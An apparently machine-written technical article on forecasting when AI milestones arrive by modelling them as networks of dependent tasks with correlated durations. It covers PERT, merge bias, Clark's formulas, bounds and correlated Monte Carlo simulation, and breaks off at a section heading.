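# Forecasting when AI milestones will arrive from networks of dependent tasks with correlated inputs

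## AI milestones as a network of dependent tasks

An AI milestone is a defined event in the development of artificial intelligence, such as the first system that can do some stated kind of work. A forecaster can guess its date directly, or can list the tasks that have to come first, estimate how long each will take, and work out when the last one will end. These tasks form a dependency network, a diagram with arrows showing which tasks must finish before others can start. Engineers have used such networks to plan missiles, ships and buildings since the late 1950s. In AI, the tasks draw on the same computing power, data and research advances, so when one runs late the others probably will too. The engineers' calculations usually leave out this correlation.

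### Start and finish times

The duration of a task is the time it takes once it can start. Where one task follows another, their durations add. Where a task has to wait for several earlier ones, it starts when the latest of them finishes, and planners call such a place in the network a merge point. These two operations are enough for a network of any size. Krivulin (1993), in *Unbiased Estimates for Gradients of Stochastic Network Performance Measures*, combines them in a single rule, which one applies to each task in turn:

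finish time of a task = latest finish time among the tasks it waits for + its own duration

A task that waits for nothing finishes after its own duration, and the whole project finishes with the latest of its final tasks.

In this invented example, which later sections also use, work on milestones A and B can start today. Each takes 5 years on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2 years. Task C starts when A and B are both done, and takes 2 years on average, with a standard deviation of 1 year. A and B use the same compute, data and algorithms.

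Suppose A takes 4 years, B takes 7 and C takes 2. Then C starts in year 7 and ends in year 9. A could have taken three years longer without delaying C, but any delay to B would have delayed C by the same amount.

### Durations as uncertain quantities

Nobody knows in advance how long A will take, so the calculation has to use probabilities. To introduce the terms, we can use a crude model in which a coin flip determines whether A takes 3 years or 7.

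The mean, or expected value, is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, which here is 5 years. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Both outcomes lie 2 years from the mean, so the variance is 4 squared years. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, or 2 years.

Suppose a coin also decides how long B takes, in the same way. The covariance of A and B is the average product of their distances from their means. If one coin decides both, they are either both long or both short, so the product is always 4 and the covariance is 4. If each has its own coin, the product is equally likely to be 4 or −4, so the covariance is 0. Correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so it always lies between −1 and 1. A covariance of 2 between A and B would mean a correlation of 2/(2 × 2) = 0.5.

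Rank correlation is the same calculation done on the ranks of the values. Suppose that in three scenarios one task takes 1, 2 and 3 years while another takes 1, 2 and 9. The ordinary correlation is 0.92 because the points do not lie on a straight line, but the rank correlation is exactly 1 because the order is the same. Stretching either scale leaves rank correlation unchanged if it preserves the order, so rank correlation is convenient when durations have lopsided distributions.

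A common choice for a task's duration is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. A lognormal duration cannot be negative, and its distribution has a long tail toward longer durations. If the mean is 5 years and the standard deviation is 2, the median is 4.6 years and the duration has an 80% chance of being between 2.8 and 7.6 years.

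### The critical path method and PERT

Network planning has two nearly simultaneous origins. In late 1956, the chemical company DuPont began a survey to find out whether computers could help manage large engineering projects. This led to the critical path method, which Kelley and Walker (1959) described in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* after using it on diagrams of up to 1,600 jobs. The method gives each job a single duration. It computes the earliest time each event can happen and then, working backward from the end date, the latest time it can happen without delaying the project. A job is critical if the time available for it equals its duration, so that any delay to it delays the project by the same amount. An unbroken chain of critical jobs from start to finish is a critical path. When A takes 4 years and B takes 7, the critical path runs through B and C. Kelley and Walker also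 sketched the case of uncertain durations, but they found it hard to say what "critical" should then mean and did not develop it further.

The U.S. Navy could not set uncertainty aside, because it was developing the Polaris submarine missile, a program of perhaps 5,000 events, many of them without precedent. Its planning project, PERT, began in January 1958. The U.S. Navy's *Program Evaluation Research Task, Summary Report, Phase 1* (1958) sets out the procedure. Engineers give three estimates for each task: an optimistic time, a likely time, and a pessimistic time that perhaps one such task in a hundred would need. Two formulas turn these into a mean and a standard deviation:

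mean = (optimistic + 4 × likely + pessimistic) / 6

standard deviation = (pessimistic − optimistic) / 6

An engineer who answered 1, 4 and 13 years would get a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, the figures for A and B. The weights are a matter of judgment, because the Navy's team had no data on how task times vary and said it chose the curve behind the formula by intuition.

Where paths merge, PERT keeps the one with the longest expected time and ignores the others. In the Navy's worked example, one path to an event takes 58 weeks on average and another takes 85, so the event gets an expected time of 85 weeks. This causes little error because the gap is more than four times the standard deviation of the longer path, so the shorter one will hardly ever finish last. The error is larger when the paths have similar expected times, as noted in the report. If two parallel tasks each take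 a year on average, with a standard deviation of one month, the expected time until both are done is about 12½ months, but PERT gives 12.

The missing half month is merge bias. When a milestone has to wait for several tasks, its expected date is later than the latest of the tasks' expected dates, because a single late task is enough to delay it. Merge bias is the difference between the two dates. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, from the US Government Accountability Office's scheduling guide, gives the example of two test programs that each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both do is 36%, and with a third such program it falls to 22%.

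How much this matters in practice depends heavily on the network. *Alternatives to PERT for stochastic network analysis* (Sullivan and Hayya, 1978) reports an analysis by MacCrimmon and Ryavec in which PERT's assumptions could throw off the expected completion time by 33% in extreme cases, but by less than 5 or 10% in realistic ones. But *Project Makespan Estimation* (Naldi and Flamini, 2017) cites a test on 20 networks of 135 tasks each, in which PERT's error in the mean averaged 24%. PERT does badly on networks with many parallel routes of similar length, and the A, B, C example has that form, since A and B have the same expected date.

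PERT also assumes that task durations are independent, so knowing how long one task takes doesn't help predict how long another will take. The Navy's team noticed that path times can be correlated even when durations are not, because a delay in a task shared by two paths lengthens both. The team saw no way to handle such paths without computing with correlated variables, but for the time being the shortcut let them skip that computation.

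Correlation between the durations themselves is more important for AI. Van Dorp and Duffey (1999), in *Statistical dependence in risk analysis for project networks using Monte Carlo methods*, call the independence assumption a serious flaw wherever tasks share a risk. In their example, a shipyard paints several parts of a ship outdoors during the same weeks, so bad weather slows all of the painting at once. Banerjee and Paul (2008), in *On path correlation and PERT bias*, say that the assumption was still the usual one a decade later.

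### What correlation does to the dates

Positive correlation widens the range of a sum but makes the expected date of a merge point earlier, as the coin example illustrates.

Suppose first that B could start only after A finished, so that the total time is the sum of the two. The expected total is 10 years whether the tasks have separate coins or share one. With separate coins, one task is long and the other short half the time, which gives a total of 10 years. Otherwise the total is 6 or 14. With a shared coin, both tasks are long or both are short, so the total is always 6 or 14 years, and the standard deviation rises from 2.8 years to 4.

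If A and B instead run in parallel, as in the example, C must wait for both. With separate coins, the wait is seven years unless both tasks are short, which happens one time in four. The expected wait is therefore 6 years, and the merge bias is one year. With one coin, A and B always finish together, so the expected wait is 5 years and there is no merge bias. However, the standard deviation of the wait rises from 1.7 years to 2.

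Calculations on construction schedules give the same result. For tasks in parallel, the National Academy of Construction's *An Overview of Correlation* (2021) reports that more correlation lowers the mean duration and raises the variance. In a network made up largely of sequences, correlation mainly changes the range. GAO simulated the schedule for building a house with and without a correlation of 0.9 between related trades. Adding the correlation moved the date with a 50% chance of completion from February 25 to February 24, and the date with an 80% chance from March 4 to March 9.

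Correcting for merge bias while still assuming independence can make an expected date less accurate than PERT's shortcut, which ignores merge bias. In the example, the shortcut gives an expected finish of 7 years, including C's 2 years. Accounting for the merge point with independent coins gives 8. If A and B are perfectly correlated, 7 is right and the more careful calculation is off by a year. In the coin version, the two answers are equally wrong at a correlation of 0.5, and the shortcut is closer above that. The crossover would be elsewhere for durations with a different distribution. Keeping the independence assumption also leaves the range too narrow.

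So far the inputs have helped or hindered both tasks at once, but tasks can also compete for an input. Mirjalili, Barghi and Shadrokh Sikari (2025), in *Resource-Based Time and Cost Prediction in Project Networks*, point to delays when parallel tasks compete for the same resources, which the assumption of independence also fails to capture. If every gain for A were a loss for B, one of the two would always take 7 years and the merge bias would be two years instead of one.

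### Where an AI milestone departs from a building project

According to Sullivan and Hayya, most network models assume that planners know with certainty all the tasks a project requires. GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* likewise calls for a schedule that represents all the work. A list of the steps to a future AI capability cannot meet this condition, because part of the work is finding out what the steps are. Adding a required task to a network can delay the finish but never bring it forward, so an incomplete list tends to give dates that are too early.

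The opposite mistake is to include tasks that turn out to be unnecessary. If C could go ahead without A, it would wait for B alone, and with separate coins its expected finish would fall from 8 years to 7. The Navy's team proposed using the earliest finish instead of the latest when a project pursues alternative solutions in parallel and drops the rest once one succeeds. They also allowed for tasks that become necessary only if an earlier one fails. Both techniques apply to AI, where several companies may be working toward the same capability by different methods, but the forecaster has to know which tasks are alternatives and which are requirements. It is easy to get this wrong, and the error from omitting a necessary task may or may not offset the error from including an unnecessary one.

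PERT's pessimistic time excludes what the U.S. Navy report calls acts of God, including the failure of a research project that every expert expected to succeed. This omission may be tolerable for a missile program with a fixed design, but one of the main ways an AI milestone could come decades late is that an approach everyone trusts stops working. A forecaster who uses the three-point method for AI should therefore probably set the pessimistic time much later than the method's instructions suggest.

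Finally, a building project has a manager, but nobody directs the whole of AI development. PERT served the Director of the Navy's Special Projects Office, who could move people and money to whatever was delaying the missile. An early trial on the propulsion system put one event in late January 1959, but according to the report, this outlook had undoubtedly changed since, because the contractor and the Navy's staff had taken remedial action. The Navy treated the calculated date as a warning and wanted to keep it from coming true. Companies and governments also respond to bottlenecks in AI development, each for its own reasons and with its own resources. A forecaster cannot direct those responses and has to allow for them when estimating how long each task will take.

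## Calculating dates from means, variances and covariances

The coin version of the A, B, C example was easy to solve because A and B had only four combined outcomes. Thirty tasks in a row, each either short or long, can have more than a billion different total durations. Cohen, Shimony and Weiss (2015) point out in *Estimating the Probability of Meeting a Deadline in Hierarchical Plans* that computing the chance of meeting a deadline is NP-hard even for a plain sequence like this, so nobody knows an exact method that stays fast as the number of tasks grows. Hagstrom proved a similar result for networks with merge points, according to Möhring (2012) in *D. Ray Fulkerson and Project Scheduling*.

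Forecasters therefore have to approximate. Moment propagation describes each uncertain date by its mean, variance and covariances with other quantities, and uses formulas to carry these numbers through the network. It needs one rule for adding durations and another for finding the latest of several finish times.

### Adding durations

If B starts when A finishes, then

mean(A + B) = mean(A) + mean(B)

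variance(A + B) = variance(A) + variance(B) + 2 × covariance(A, B)

Both formulas hold whatever the shape of the distributions. A and B each have a standard deviation of 2 years, so a correlation of 0.6 means a covariance of 0.6 × 2 × 2 = 2.4. The variance of the total is then 4 + 4 + 2 × 2.4 = 12.8, and the standard deviation is 3.6 years, compared with 2.8 if A and B were uncorrelated.

In a longer sequence, the variance of the total time is the sum of the tasks' variances plus twice the sum of the covariances between every pair of tasks. Pairs soon outnumber tasks, so the covariances come to dominate. If each of ten tasks has a standard deviation of 1 year, the total has a standard deviation of 3.2 years when the tasks are independent and 8 years when each of the 45 pairs has a correlation of 0.6.

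The calculation also has to track the covariance of the total, A + B, with every other quantity in the network. For any such quantity Q, this is the covariance of A with Q plus the covariance of B with Q.

### The later of two finish times

A merge point takes more work because either A or B may finish last. *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables* (Clark, 1961) gives formulas for when A and B are jointly normal, meaning that A, B and every weighted sum of the two follow bell curves. Clark intended the formulas for PERT. *Useful Bounds on the Expected Maximum of Correlated Normal Variables* (Ross, 2003) summarizes the argument for working from one event to the next, which is that a project ends when its longest path does, but a large network has too many paths to list.

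Write M for the later of A and B. The calculation starts from the difference between them:

d = √(variance(A) + variance(B) − 2 × covariance(A, B))

z = (mean(A) − mean(B)) / d

p = Φ(z)

Here d is the standard deviation of A − B, and z is how much later A is expected than B, in units of d. Φ(z) is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, which makes p the chance that A finishes after B. Then

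mean(M) = p × mean(A) + (1 − p) × mean(B) + d × φ(z)

mean(M²) = p × (mean(A)² + variance(A)) + (1 − p) × (mean(B)² + variance(B)) + (mean(A) + mean(B)) × d × φ(z)

variance(M) = mean(M²) − mean(M)²

where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. It is 0.399 at z = 0 and falls toward zero on either side. If d is zero, A and B always finish the same distance apart, and M simply takes the numbers of the later one.

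Correlation affects the mean only through d. A delay that is the same for A and B cancels out of the difference between them, so a higher correlation makes d smaller, which reduces the merge bias. Ross cites a theorem by Vitale that extends this to any number of normal variables. If the means stay the same and no pairwise difference becomes less variable, the expected maximum cannot fall.

When A and B have the same expected date, the merge bias is 0.399 × d. It shrinks fast as the expected dates move apart, and is 0.0085 × d when z is 2 (Kučera and Zimmermann, 2026, *Propagating Elevation-Map Uncertainty Through the Contact Maximum in Closed Form*). Their paper uses Clark's formulas for a planetary rover whose wheel rests on the highest of several patches of ground of uncertain height.

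Clark's last formula gives the covariance of M with a third variable Q:

covariance(M, Q) = p × covariance(A, Q) + (1 − p) × covariance(B, Q)

M equals A with probability p and B otherwise, so its covariance with Q is the average of A's and B's covariances with Q, weighted by p and 1 − p. This formula is exact if A, B and Q are jointly normal. Without it, a forecaster could calculate the date of the first merge point correctly but would not know how that date covaries with the tasks that follow.

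### The A, B, C example

A and B both have a mean of 5 years, so z is 0 and p is ½. If they are independent, d = √8 = 2.83 years, and the expected merge date is 5 + 2.83 × 0.399 = 6.13 years, with a standard deviation of 1.65. At a correlation of 0.6, d falls to √3.2 = 1.79 years, the expected merge date falls to 5.71 years, and the standard deviation rises to 1.87.

Task C adds 2 years to the mean. If C is independent of A and B, it also adds 1 to the variance. If C has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them, its covariance with each is 0.6 × 2 × 1 = 1.2, and Clark's last formula gives a covariance of 1.2 with M as well. The variance of the finish date is then 3.49 + 1 + 2 × 1.2 = 6.89, and the standard deviation is 2.62 years. The table gives means in years, with standard deviations in parentheses. The ranges are calculated as if the finish date were normally distributed.

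| Correlation | A and B both done | C done | 80% range for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.13 (1.65) | 8.13 (1.93) | 5.7 to 10.6 |
| 0.6 between A and B only | 5.71 (1.87) | 7.71 (2.12) | 5.0 to 10.4 |
| 0.6 among all three | 5.71 (1.87) | 7.71 (2.62) | 4.3 to 11.1 |

If the last row is right, a forecaster who assumes independence puts the expected finish five months too late and the date with a 90% chance of completion half a year too early. The error in the mean grows with the number of parallel tasks. With ten tasks like A instead of two, the expected merge date is 8.08 years under independence and 6.95 years at a correlation of 0.6.

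PERT's shortcut gives 7 years for the finish of C, which at a correlation of 0.6 is still less accurate than assuming independence. The two methods are equally wrong at a correlation of 0.5 in the coin version and 0.75 with normal durations.

### Alternative routes

When parallel tasks are alternatives, the earliest finish counts, and the same formulas apply. As Hennig (2009), in *Expectation Propagation on the Maximum of Correlated Normal Variables*, notes, the minimum of a set of numbers is the maximum of their negatives with the sign reversed. One therefore changes the signs of the means, applies Clark's formulas, and changes the sign of the result. For the earlier of A and B this gives

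mean = (1 − p) × mean(A) + p × mean(B) − d × φ(z)

If either A or B were enough for C to start, the expected wait would be 3.87 years at a correlation of 0 and 4.29 years at 0.6. Correlation now makes the expected date later, because a second route helps less if it tends to be delayed when the first is. Whether correlation makes a forecast earlier or later therefore depends on whether the parallel tasks are requirements or alternatives, and in a network that contains both, it can do either.

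### Larger networks

To process a whole network, we work through the tasks in an order that puts each one after the tasks it depends on. At each task, we merge the finish times of its predecessors, add the task's own duration, and update the result's covariances with all the quantities it will later be combined with. If three tasks lead into a merge point, we merge two of them, treat the result as normal, and merge that with the third. Treating the result as normal is an approximation, because the later of two normal variables is not itself normal.

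*Correlation-Aware Heuristics for Evaluating the Distribution of the Longest Path Length*, by Canon and Jeannot, describes a method due to Sculli that ignores covariances by setting the correlation to zero in Clark's formulas at every merge. This is wrong wherever two paths share an earlier task, as the Navy's team had noticed. Suppose A and B had independent durations but both had to wait for a preliminary task with a mean of 3 years and a standard deviation of 2. The two paths would then have a correlation of 0.5, since half the variance of each comes from the preliminary task. The expected merge date is 9.13 years, but Sculli's method gives 9.60. Canon and Jeannot warn that such errors can build up to a significant size in a large graph.

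They propose two remedies. One estimates the correlation between two paths from the last task they share, and the other builds a table of correlations as it moves through the network. But both assume that task durations are independent, so neither accounts for shared inputs.

### Common factors

Designers of computer chips have to deal with both kinds of correlation in networks of millions of parts. A signal passes through a series of gates and wires, each of which adds a delay, and a gate's output has to wait for the last of its inputs. Variations in manufacturing, voltage or temperature change many delays at once. Visweswariah, Ravindran and colleagues, in *First-Order Incremental Block-Based Statistical Timing Analysis*, a method developed largely at IBM and published in 2004, write every delay and every arrival time in the same form:

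time = base value + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + uR

X₁, X₂ and so on are the common factors, each scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the simplest version they are independent. The weights w₁, w₂ and so on measure how strongly this delay responds to each factor. R is random variation that affects only this delay, and u is its weight. The covariance between two delays is then the sum, over the common factors, of the products of their weights, so the forecaster doesn't have to specify a correlation for every pair.

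When two times are added, their base values and weights add, and their private parts combine as the square root of the sum of squares. At a merge point, Clark's formulas give the mean and variance of the result. The result's weight on each factor is p times A's weight plus 1 − p times B's, where p is the probability that A finishes last. If p is 75%, for example, the weight is three quarters of A's plus one quarter of B's. The last step is to choose u so that the total variance matches Clark's.

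The blending rule is Clark's covariance formula with a common factor in place of Q. *The maximum of a strongly correlated Gaussian process* (2026) gives a more general argument for the rule: the best linear approximation to the largest of several jointly normal variables weights each variable by its chance of being the largest.

In the example, a single common factor can produce the correlation of 0.6 among all three tasks. A and B each have a weight of 1.55 years on the factor and a private part of 1.26 years, while C has a weight of 0.77 and a private part of 0.63. After the merge, the weight stays at 1.55 but the private part falls to 1.04. Adding C gives a weight of 2.32 and a private part of 1.22, which together give the standard deviation of 2.62 years found above.

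The common factor accounts for 60% of the variance of each task but 78% of the variance of the finish, because the variation that tasks share adds up in full, while the variation specific to each task partly cancels out. The factor's weight is 2.3 years, which means the finish is 2.3 years later if the factor turns out one standard deviation worse than expected. For an AI forecast, the factors would be inputs such as compute, and their weights have to come from data or experts.

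The form loses some information because it combines all the private variation in a finish time into one term and treats the private terms of two finish times as unrelated. If two paths share a task, that task's private variation affects both, but the calculation leaves out the resulting correlation. Kučera and Zimmermann avoid the problem by recording each result's covariance with every original quantity. This adds almost no computation for a network of a few dozen AI milestones.

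We can also use p to define "critical" when durations are uncertain, which Kelley and Walker had found hard to do. Visweswariah and colleagues define the criticality of a path as the probability that it is the critical path. They calculate it by multiplying together each link's chance of determining the next start. A path with three links whose chances are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 is critical with probability 0.15. In the A, B, C example, A and B are each critical half the time, and C always is. The multiplication treats the links as independent, which the IBM team calls not quite correct, and strong shared inputs probably increase the error.

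Their test on a small chip shows the same pattern as the milestone example. The longest path had about 60 stages and a nominal delay of 23.06 nanoseconds. When every delay varied by 5% from common causes, the expected delay was 23.01 nanoseconds with a standard deviation of 0.9. When every delay varied by 5% independently, the expected delay rose to 23.62 but the standard deviation was only 0.13.

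### Lognormal durations

A normal distribution allows negative durations. The chance of one is only 0.6% for a task with a mean of 5 years and a standard deviation of 2, but it is 16% when the standard deviation equals the mean. Lognormal durations are always positive, but the sum of two lognormal variables is not lognormal, and its distribution has no simple formula.

The Fenton–Wilkinson method, which comes from communications engineering, replaces the sum with the lognormal distribution that has the same mean and variance. One first computes the mean and variance of the sum as before, including the covariances, and then finds the matching parameters on the logarithmic scale:

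variance of the logarithm = ln(1 + variance / mean²)

mean of the logarithm = ln(mean) − ½ × variance of the logarithm

If A is followed by B and their durations have a correlation of 0.6, the total has a mean of 10 years and a variance of 12.8. In a lognormal distribution with that mean and variance, the logarithm of the total has a variance of ln(1.128) = 0.120 and a standard deviation of 0.347. The median total is then 9.4 years and the 80% range is 6.0 to 14.7 years. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance would give a range of 5.4 to 14.6. Matching the mean and variance works well when the spread is modest, but when the spread is very large, it fits the late dates better than the early ones.

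Forecasters who state the correlation between the logarithms, say r, have to convert it. The covariance of two lognormal durations is

covariance = mean(A) × mean(B) × (exp(r × s × t) − 1)

where s and t are the standard deviations of the two logarithms. Here the difference is small, since r has to be 0.62 to give an ordinary correlation of 0.6.

Merge points are easier to handle than sums, because the longer of two durations also has the larger logarithm. A forecaster can apply Clark's formulas to the logarithms at each merge, convert the result back to years, and use Fenton–Wilkinson matching to add the next task's duration.

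### How large the errors are

For two normal durations, Clark's mean and variance are exact, but the shape of the distribution is only approximate. The longer of two independent normal durations has a longer tail on the late side than the normal curve that replaces it. In the example with independent tasks, the chance that A or B is still unfinished at year 11 is 0.27%, but the normal approximation gives 0.16%.

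These differences accumulate when several tasks meet, and the result depends on the order in which they are merged. Suppose four independent tasks like A have to finish. The exact expected date is 7.06 years, with a standard deviation of 1.40. Merging one task at a time gives 7.06 and 1.37, while merging two pairs and then combining them gives 7.06 and 1.36. Both orders get the mean almost exactly right but understate the spread. *Advances in Computation of the Maximum of a Set of Gaussian Random Variables* (Sinha, Zhou and Shenoy, 2007) measured the error of Clark's method and used it to choose a better order, which improved accuracy.

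Kučera and Zimmermann found the same weakness on a larger scale. They compared the method with at least 20,000 random samples for each of 317 stretches of rover driving, where the quantity to predict combined many uncertain maxima. The median error in the mean was 0.19%, against 2.3% for a shortcut that, like PERT, keeps only the candidate with the highest mean. Changing the order of merging had little effect on two test drives, typically changing the mean by less than 0.1% and the standard deviation by less than 0.35%.

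The method underestimated the overall standard deviation by a median of 6.1%, although its standard deviations for single maxima were typically within 1.4%. Most of the shortfall arose because the method made the covariances between results slightly too small. A correction fitted to the two test drives reduced the median error in the overall standard deviation to 2.8%. A milestone network also adds up the results of many merges, so the method will probably make its range somewhat too narrow as well, though the error may differ in size from the rover's.

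Visweswariah and colleagues checked their calculation against 10,000 random samples for the most critical endpoint of the small chip. The mean, spread and tails agreed reasonably well, and the calculation took 18 seconds while sampling took 14 hours. Speed matters much less today for a network the size of an AI forecast. Ross mentions a more lasting advantage, which is that formulas have no sampling noise to obscure the effect of small changes in the assumptions.

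These tests all used normal inputs. AI durations are unlikely to be normal, and the errors are larger when they aren't. Suppose A and B are lognormal with the same means and standard deviations as before. The exact expected merge date is then 6.07 years if they are independent and 5.67 if their correlation is 0.6. The normal formulas give 6.13 and 5.71, which are only two or three weeks late. But they underestimate the standard deviations, giving 1.65 and 1.87 years when the exact values are 2.03 and 2.12. For skewed durations, the method is therefore much more reliable for the expected date than for the range.

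The normal approximation is even less accurate when durations have two peaks. An AI task might take 3 years if the current approach works and 7 if researchers have to find another, as in the coin version of the example. At a correlation of 0.6, the exact expected wait is 5.4 years, and the normal formulas give 5.71. The exact distribution has only two possible dates, but the normal approximation peaks between them, at a date that cannot occur.

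An alternative is to represent each duration by a short list of possible values and their probabilities instead of a mean and variance. Naldi and Flamini report that a method of this kind by Yao and Chu had an average error of 2.42% in the test of 20 networks in which PERT's error averaged 24%. Cohen and colleagues developed a version with a guaranteed limit on its error. After each addition, their algorithm shortens the list by moving small probabilities to the next earlier value, and the errors from these steps add up. The guarantee requires independent durations, so it is of limited use when tasks share inputs.

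### Bounds on the finish date

If the correlations are unknown, it may be more honest to bound the finish date than to estimate it. Möhring proves that setting every duration to its mean never gives a date later than the true expected finish, whatever the correlations. The two dates are equal only if one path is certain to be the longest, and the gap can be large. For eight independent parallel tasks that each take a uniformly distributed time between 0 and 2 years, using the means gives 1 year. The true expectation is 1.78 years, and the chance of finishing within 1 year is 1 in 256.

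In 1962, the mathematician D. R. Fulkerson published a better lower bound. His method computes the expected latest arrival at each event in turn, holding earlier event dates fixed at the values already found. It allows correlation among tasks that end at the same merge point. For A, B and C it gives 8.13 or 7.71 years, the same as before, because no uncertain event precedes A and B.

Ross gives a formula for an upper bound on the expected merge date that holds under any dependence between the tasks. For A and B, the bound is 6.60 years, which is reached when any delay in one task comes with an equal speedup in the other. The expected finish of C is therefore between 7 and 8.60 years whatever the correlations are, and between 7 and 8.13 years if A and B are not negatively correlated.

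Naldi and Flamini describe two other bounds, by Kleindorfer, that apply to the whole distribution. At each merge point, the pessimistic bound is the product of the probabilities that the incoming paths are done by a given date, and the optimistic bound is the smallest of those probabilities. A and B each have an 84% chance of being done by year 7, so the chance that both are done by then is between 71% and 84%. At a correlation of 0.6, it is about 76%.

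But Kleindorfer's method then adds the next task as if its duration were independent of its start. For C, this gives bounds of about 98% and 99% on the chance of finishing by year 12. If C has a correlation of 0.6 with A and B, the chance is about 95%, below both bounds. The bounds hold for tasks that only run in parallel, but they can fail when a shared input also affects the tasks that follow.

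## Simulating the network with correlated inputs

Monte Carlo simulation avoids most of the approximations in the formulas. A computer draws a duration for every task, calculates the dates from those durations, and repeats this thousands of times with new draws. Merge points need no special treatment, because in any one run the latest finish time is the largest of a few numbers. The hard part is drawing durations that rise and fall together by the right amount.

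### The algorithm

1. Draw a duration for every task.
2. Compute each task's start and finish times in network order, as for fixed durations.
3. Record the date of each milestone and which tasks lay on the critical path.
4. Repeat, often 10,000 times.

The chance of reaching a milestone by year 10 is the share of runs in which it arrives by then, and the median date is the middle one when the recorded dates are sorted.

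These results contain sampling error, so another 10,000 runs would give slightly different shares. For a true probability p and N runs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N). At 50% and 10,000 runs it is half a percentage point, so the estimate falls within one point of the truth about 95% of the time. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. The error is larger relative to the estimate for rare outcomes. An event with a 1 in 1,000 chance occurs in only about ten of the 10,000 runs, and the standard error is almost a third of the estimate. In *On Simulating Nondeterministic Stochastic Activity Networks*, Barbosa, Ferreira and colleagues choose the number of runs with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which limits the error over all dates at once. With 10,000 runs, the whole curve of probabilities by date has a 95% chance of being within 1.4 points of the truth.

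Running a simulation more times makes its estimate more precise but doesn't correct wrong assumptions, so a simulation with the wrong correlation will converge on the wrong date. To see how much an assumption matters, a forecaster should run the simulation with that assumption and with an alternative, using the same underlying random numbers for both so that most of the random variation cancels out of the comparison.

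### Correlated normals: the Gaussian copula

A copula joins separate distributions into one joint distribution with a chosen dependence. The Gaussian copula borrows its dependence from normal variables. aggregate's *The Iman-Conover Method*, part of the documentation for a piece of actuarial software, sets out the steps for each run:

1. Draw an independent standard normal number for each task.
2. Mix these numbers to produce normals with the desired correlations.
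3. Convert each mixed number to a percentile with Φ.
4. Look up the duration at that percentile of the task's own distribution.

For A, B and C with correlations of 0.6, the mixing in step 2 is

Z(A) = Y₁

Z(B) = 0.6Y₁ + 0.8Y₂

Z(C) = 0.6Y₁ + 0.3Y₂ + 0.742Y₃

where the Y's are the independent draws. The weights come from the Cholesky decomposition, a standard routine that fails if the correlations contradict one another.

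Suppose the draws are 1.0, −0.5 and 0.4. The mixed values are then 1.0, 0.2 and 0.75, which are the 84th, 58th and 77th percentiles. With lognormal durations, A takes 6.8 years, B takes 5.0 and C takes 2.5. C starts when A finishes and ends in year 9.4.

The correlation of 0.6 is between the normals, and the correlation between the durations will be different. Correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and step 4 stretches the scale unevenly. On a lognormal scale, moving from two to three standard deviations above the median adds far more years than moving from zero to one. The effect is small for A and B, whose durations have a correlation of 0.58. If each duration's standard deviation equaled its mean, the correlation would be 0.52, and if it were three times the mean, 0.33. In the coin version, where each task takes either 3 or 7 years, it would be 0.41. Van Dorp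 and Duffey mention extreme cases in which the conversion turns a correlation of 1 into 0.

Rank correlation survives step 4 if the durations are continuous, so it is safer to specify a rank correlation and work back to the normals:

correlation of the normals = 2 × sin(π × rank correlation / 6)

A rank correlation of 0.6 requires a correlation of 0.618 between the normals.

### Reordering independent samples: the Iman–Conover method

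Sometimes the durations arrive as a list of values, perhaps from another model, with no formula for their distribution. Iman and Conover (1980), in *Risk Methodology for Geologic Disposal of Radioactive Waste*, found a way to correlate such lists without changing any of the numbers. They needed it for a computer model of buried waste in which the properties of the rock were related to the time groundwater took to reach the waste. In the version that aggregate describes, the steps are:

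1. Draw a full list of durations for each task, one per run, independently of the other tasks.
2. Make a reference table with a row for each run and a column for each task. Fill every column with the same evenly spaced percentiles of the standard normal distribution, shuffled separately.
3. Remove any accidental correlation between the columns, then mix them with the Cholesky weights.
4. Rearrange each task's durations to match the order of its reference column, so that the shortest duration goes in the row with the smallest reference value, and so on.

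If the four draws for B are 3, 4, 5 and 8 years, and the values in its reference column rank 3, 1, 4 and 2 from top to bottom (with 1 the smallest), then B takes 5, 3, 8 and 4 years in the four runs.

Iman and Conover tested how closely their original version, which shuffled whole numbers instead of normal percentiles, matched its target correlations. For a target rank correlation of 0.75, the average correlation over 100 repetitions was 0.724 with 15 runs and 0.743 with 100 runs, and the standard deviation fell from 0.062 to 0.009. In the waste model, which had 15 inputs and 100 runs, all 105 pairs of inputs were within 0.036 of their targets. With thousands of runs, the error should be negligible.

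With normal percentiles as the reference, the method produces essentially the same dependence as the Gaussian copula. The main practical difference is that the copula generates one run at a time, while the reordered sample must be used whole. According to aggregate, the first few rows should not be treated as a random sample, because some programs return the rows in a particular order.

### Common risk drivers

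Both methods so far need a correlation for every pair of tasks and are silent about its cause. A risk driver is a named cause, such as the price of compute, that changes several durations at once:

1. List the drivers and the tasks that each one affects.
2. In each run, draw one value for each driver, as a multiplier that is 1 under normal conditions.
3. Draw each task's own duration independently.
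4. Multiply it by every driver that affects the task.

Each task's duration is a product of lognormal multipliers, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. If tasks A and B share one driver that accounts for 60% of the variance of each task's log duration, the two log durations have a correlation of 0.6. To match the example, the driver's logarithm needs a standard deviation of 0.30. A driver value one standard deviation worse than the median then makes both tasks take 35% longer.

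The simulation can easily count a risk twice. An engineer who estimates that A will take 3 to 8 years may already be allowing for expensive compute, and multiplying that estimate by a compute driver would add the risk again. The estimates therefore have to describe durations under stated normal conditions.

Van Dorp and Duffey's method keeps each task's full range as the expert gave it. In each run, the computer draws a percentile for the driver, such as the 80th percentile of bad weather. For each affected task, it then picks a percentile at random from a band around that value, reflecting anything below 0 or above 100 back into range, and looks up the task's duration at that percentile. A narrower band means stronger dependence. Once the driver's percentile is fixed, the tasks are independent of each other, so 100 tasks need 100 band widths instead of 4,950 pairwise correlations.

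Their method allows only one driver per task. Van Dorp (2003) later judged this too restrictive in *Statistical Dependence through Common Risk Factors*. In the newer model, a weighted sum of several drivers determines where the band lies. With five drivers and 100 tasks, the model needs 600 numbers, which is still a lot to ask of experts, although similar tasks can share values.

### When extreme delays come together

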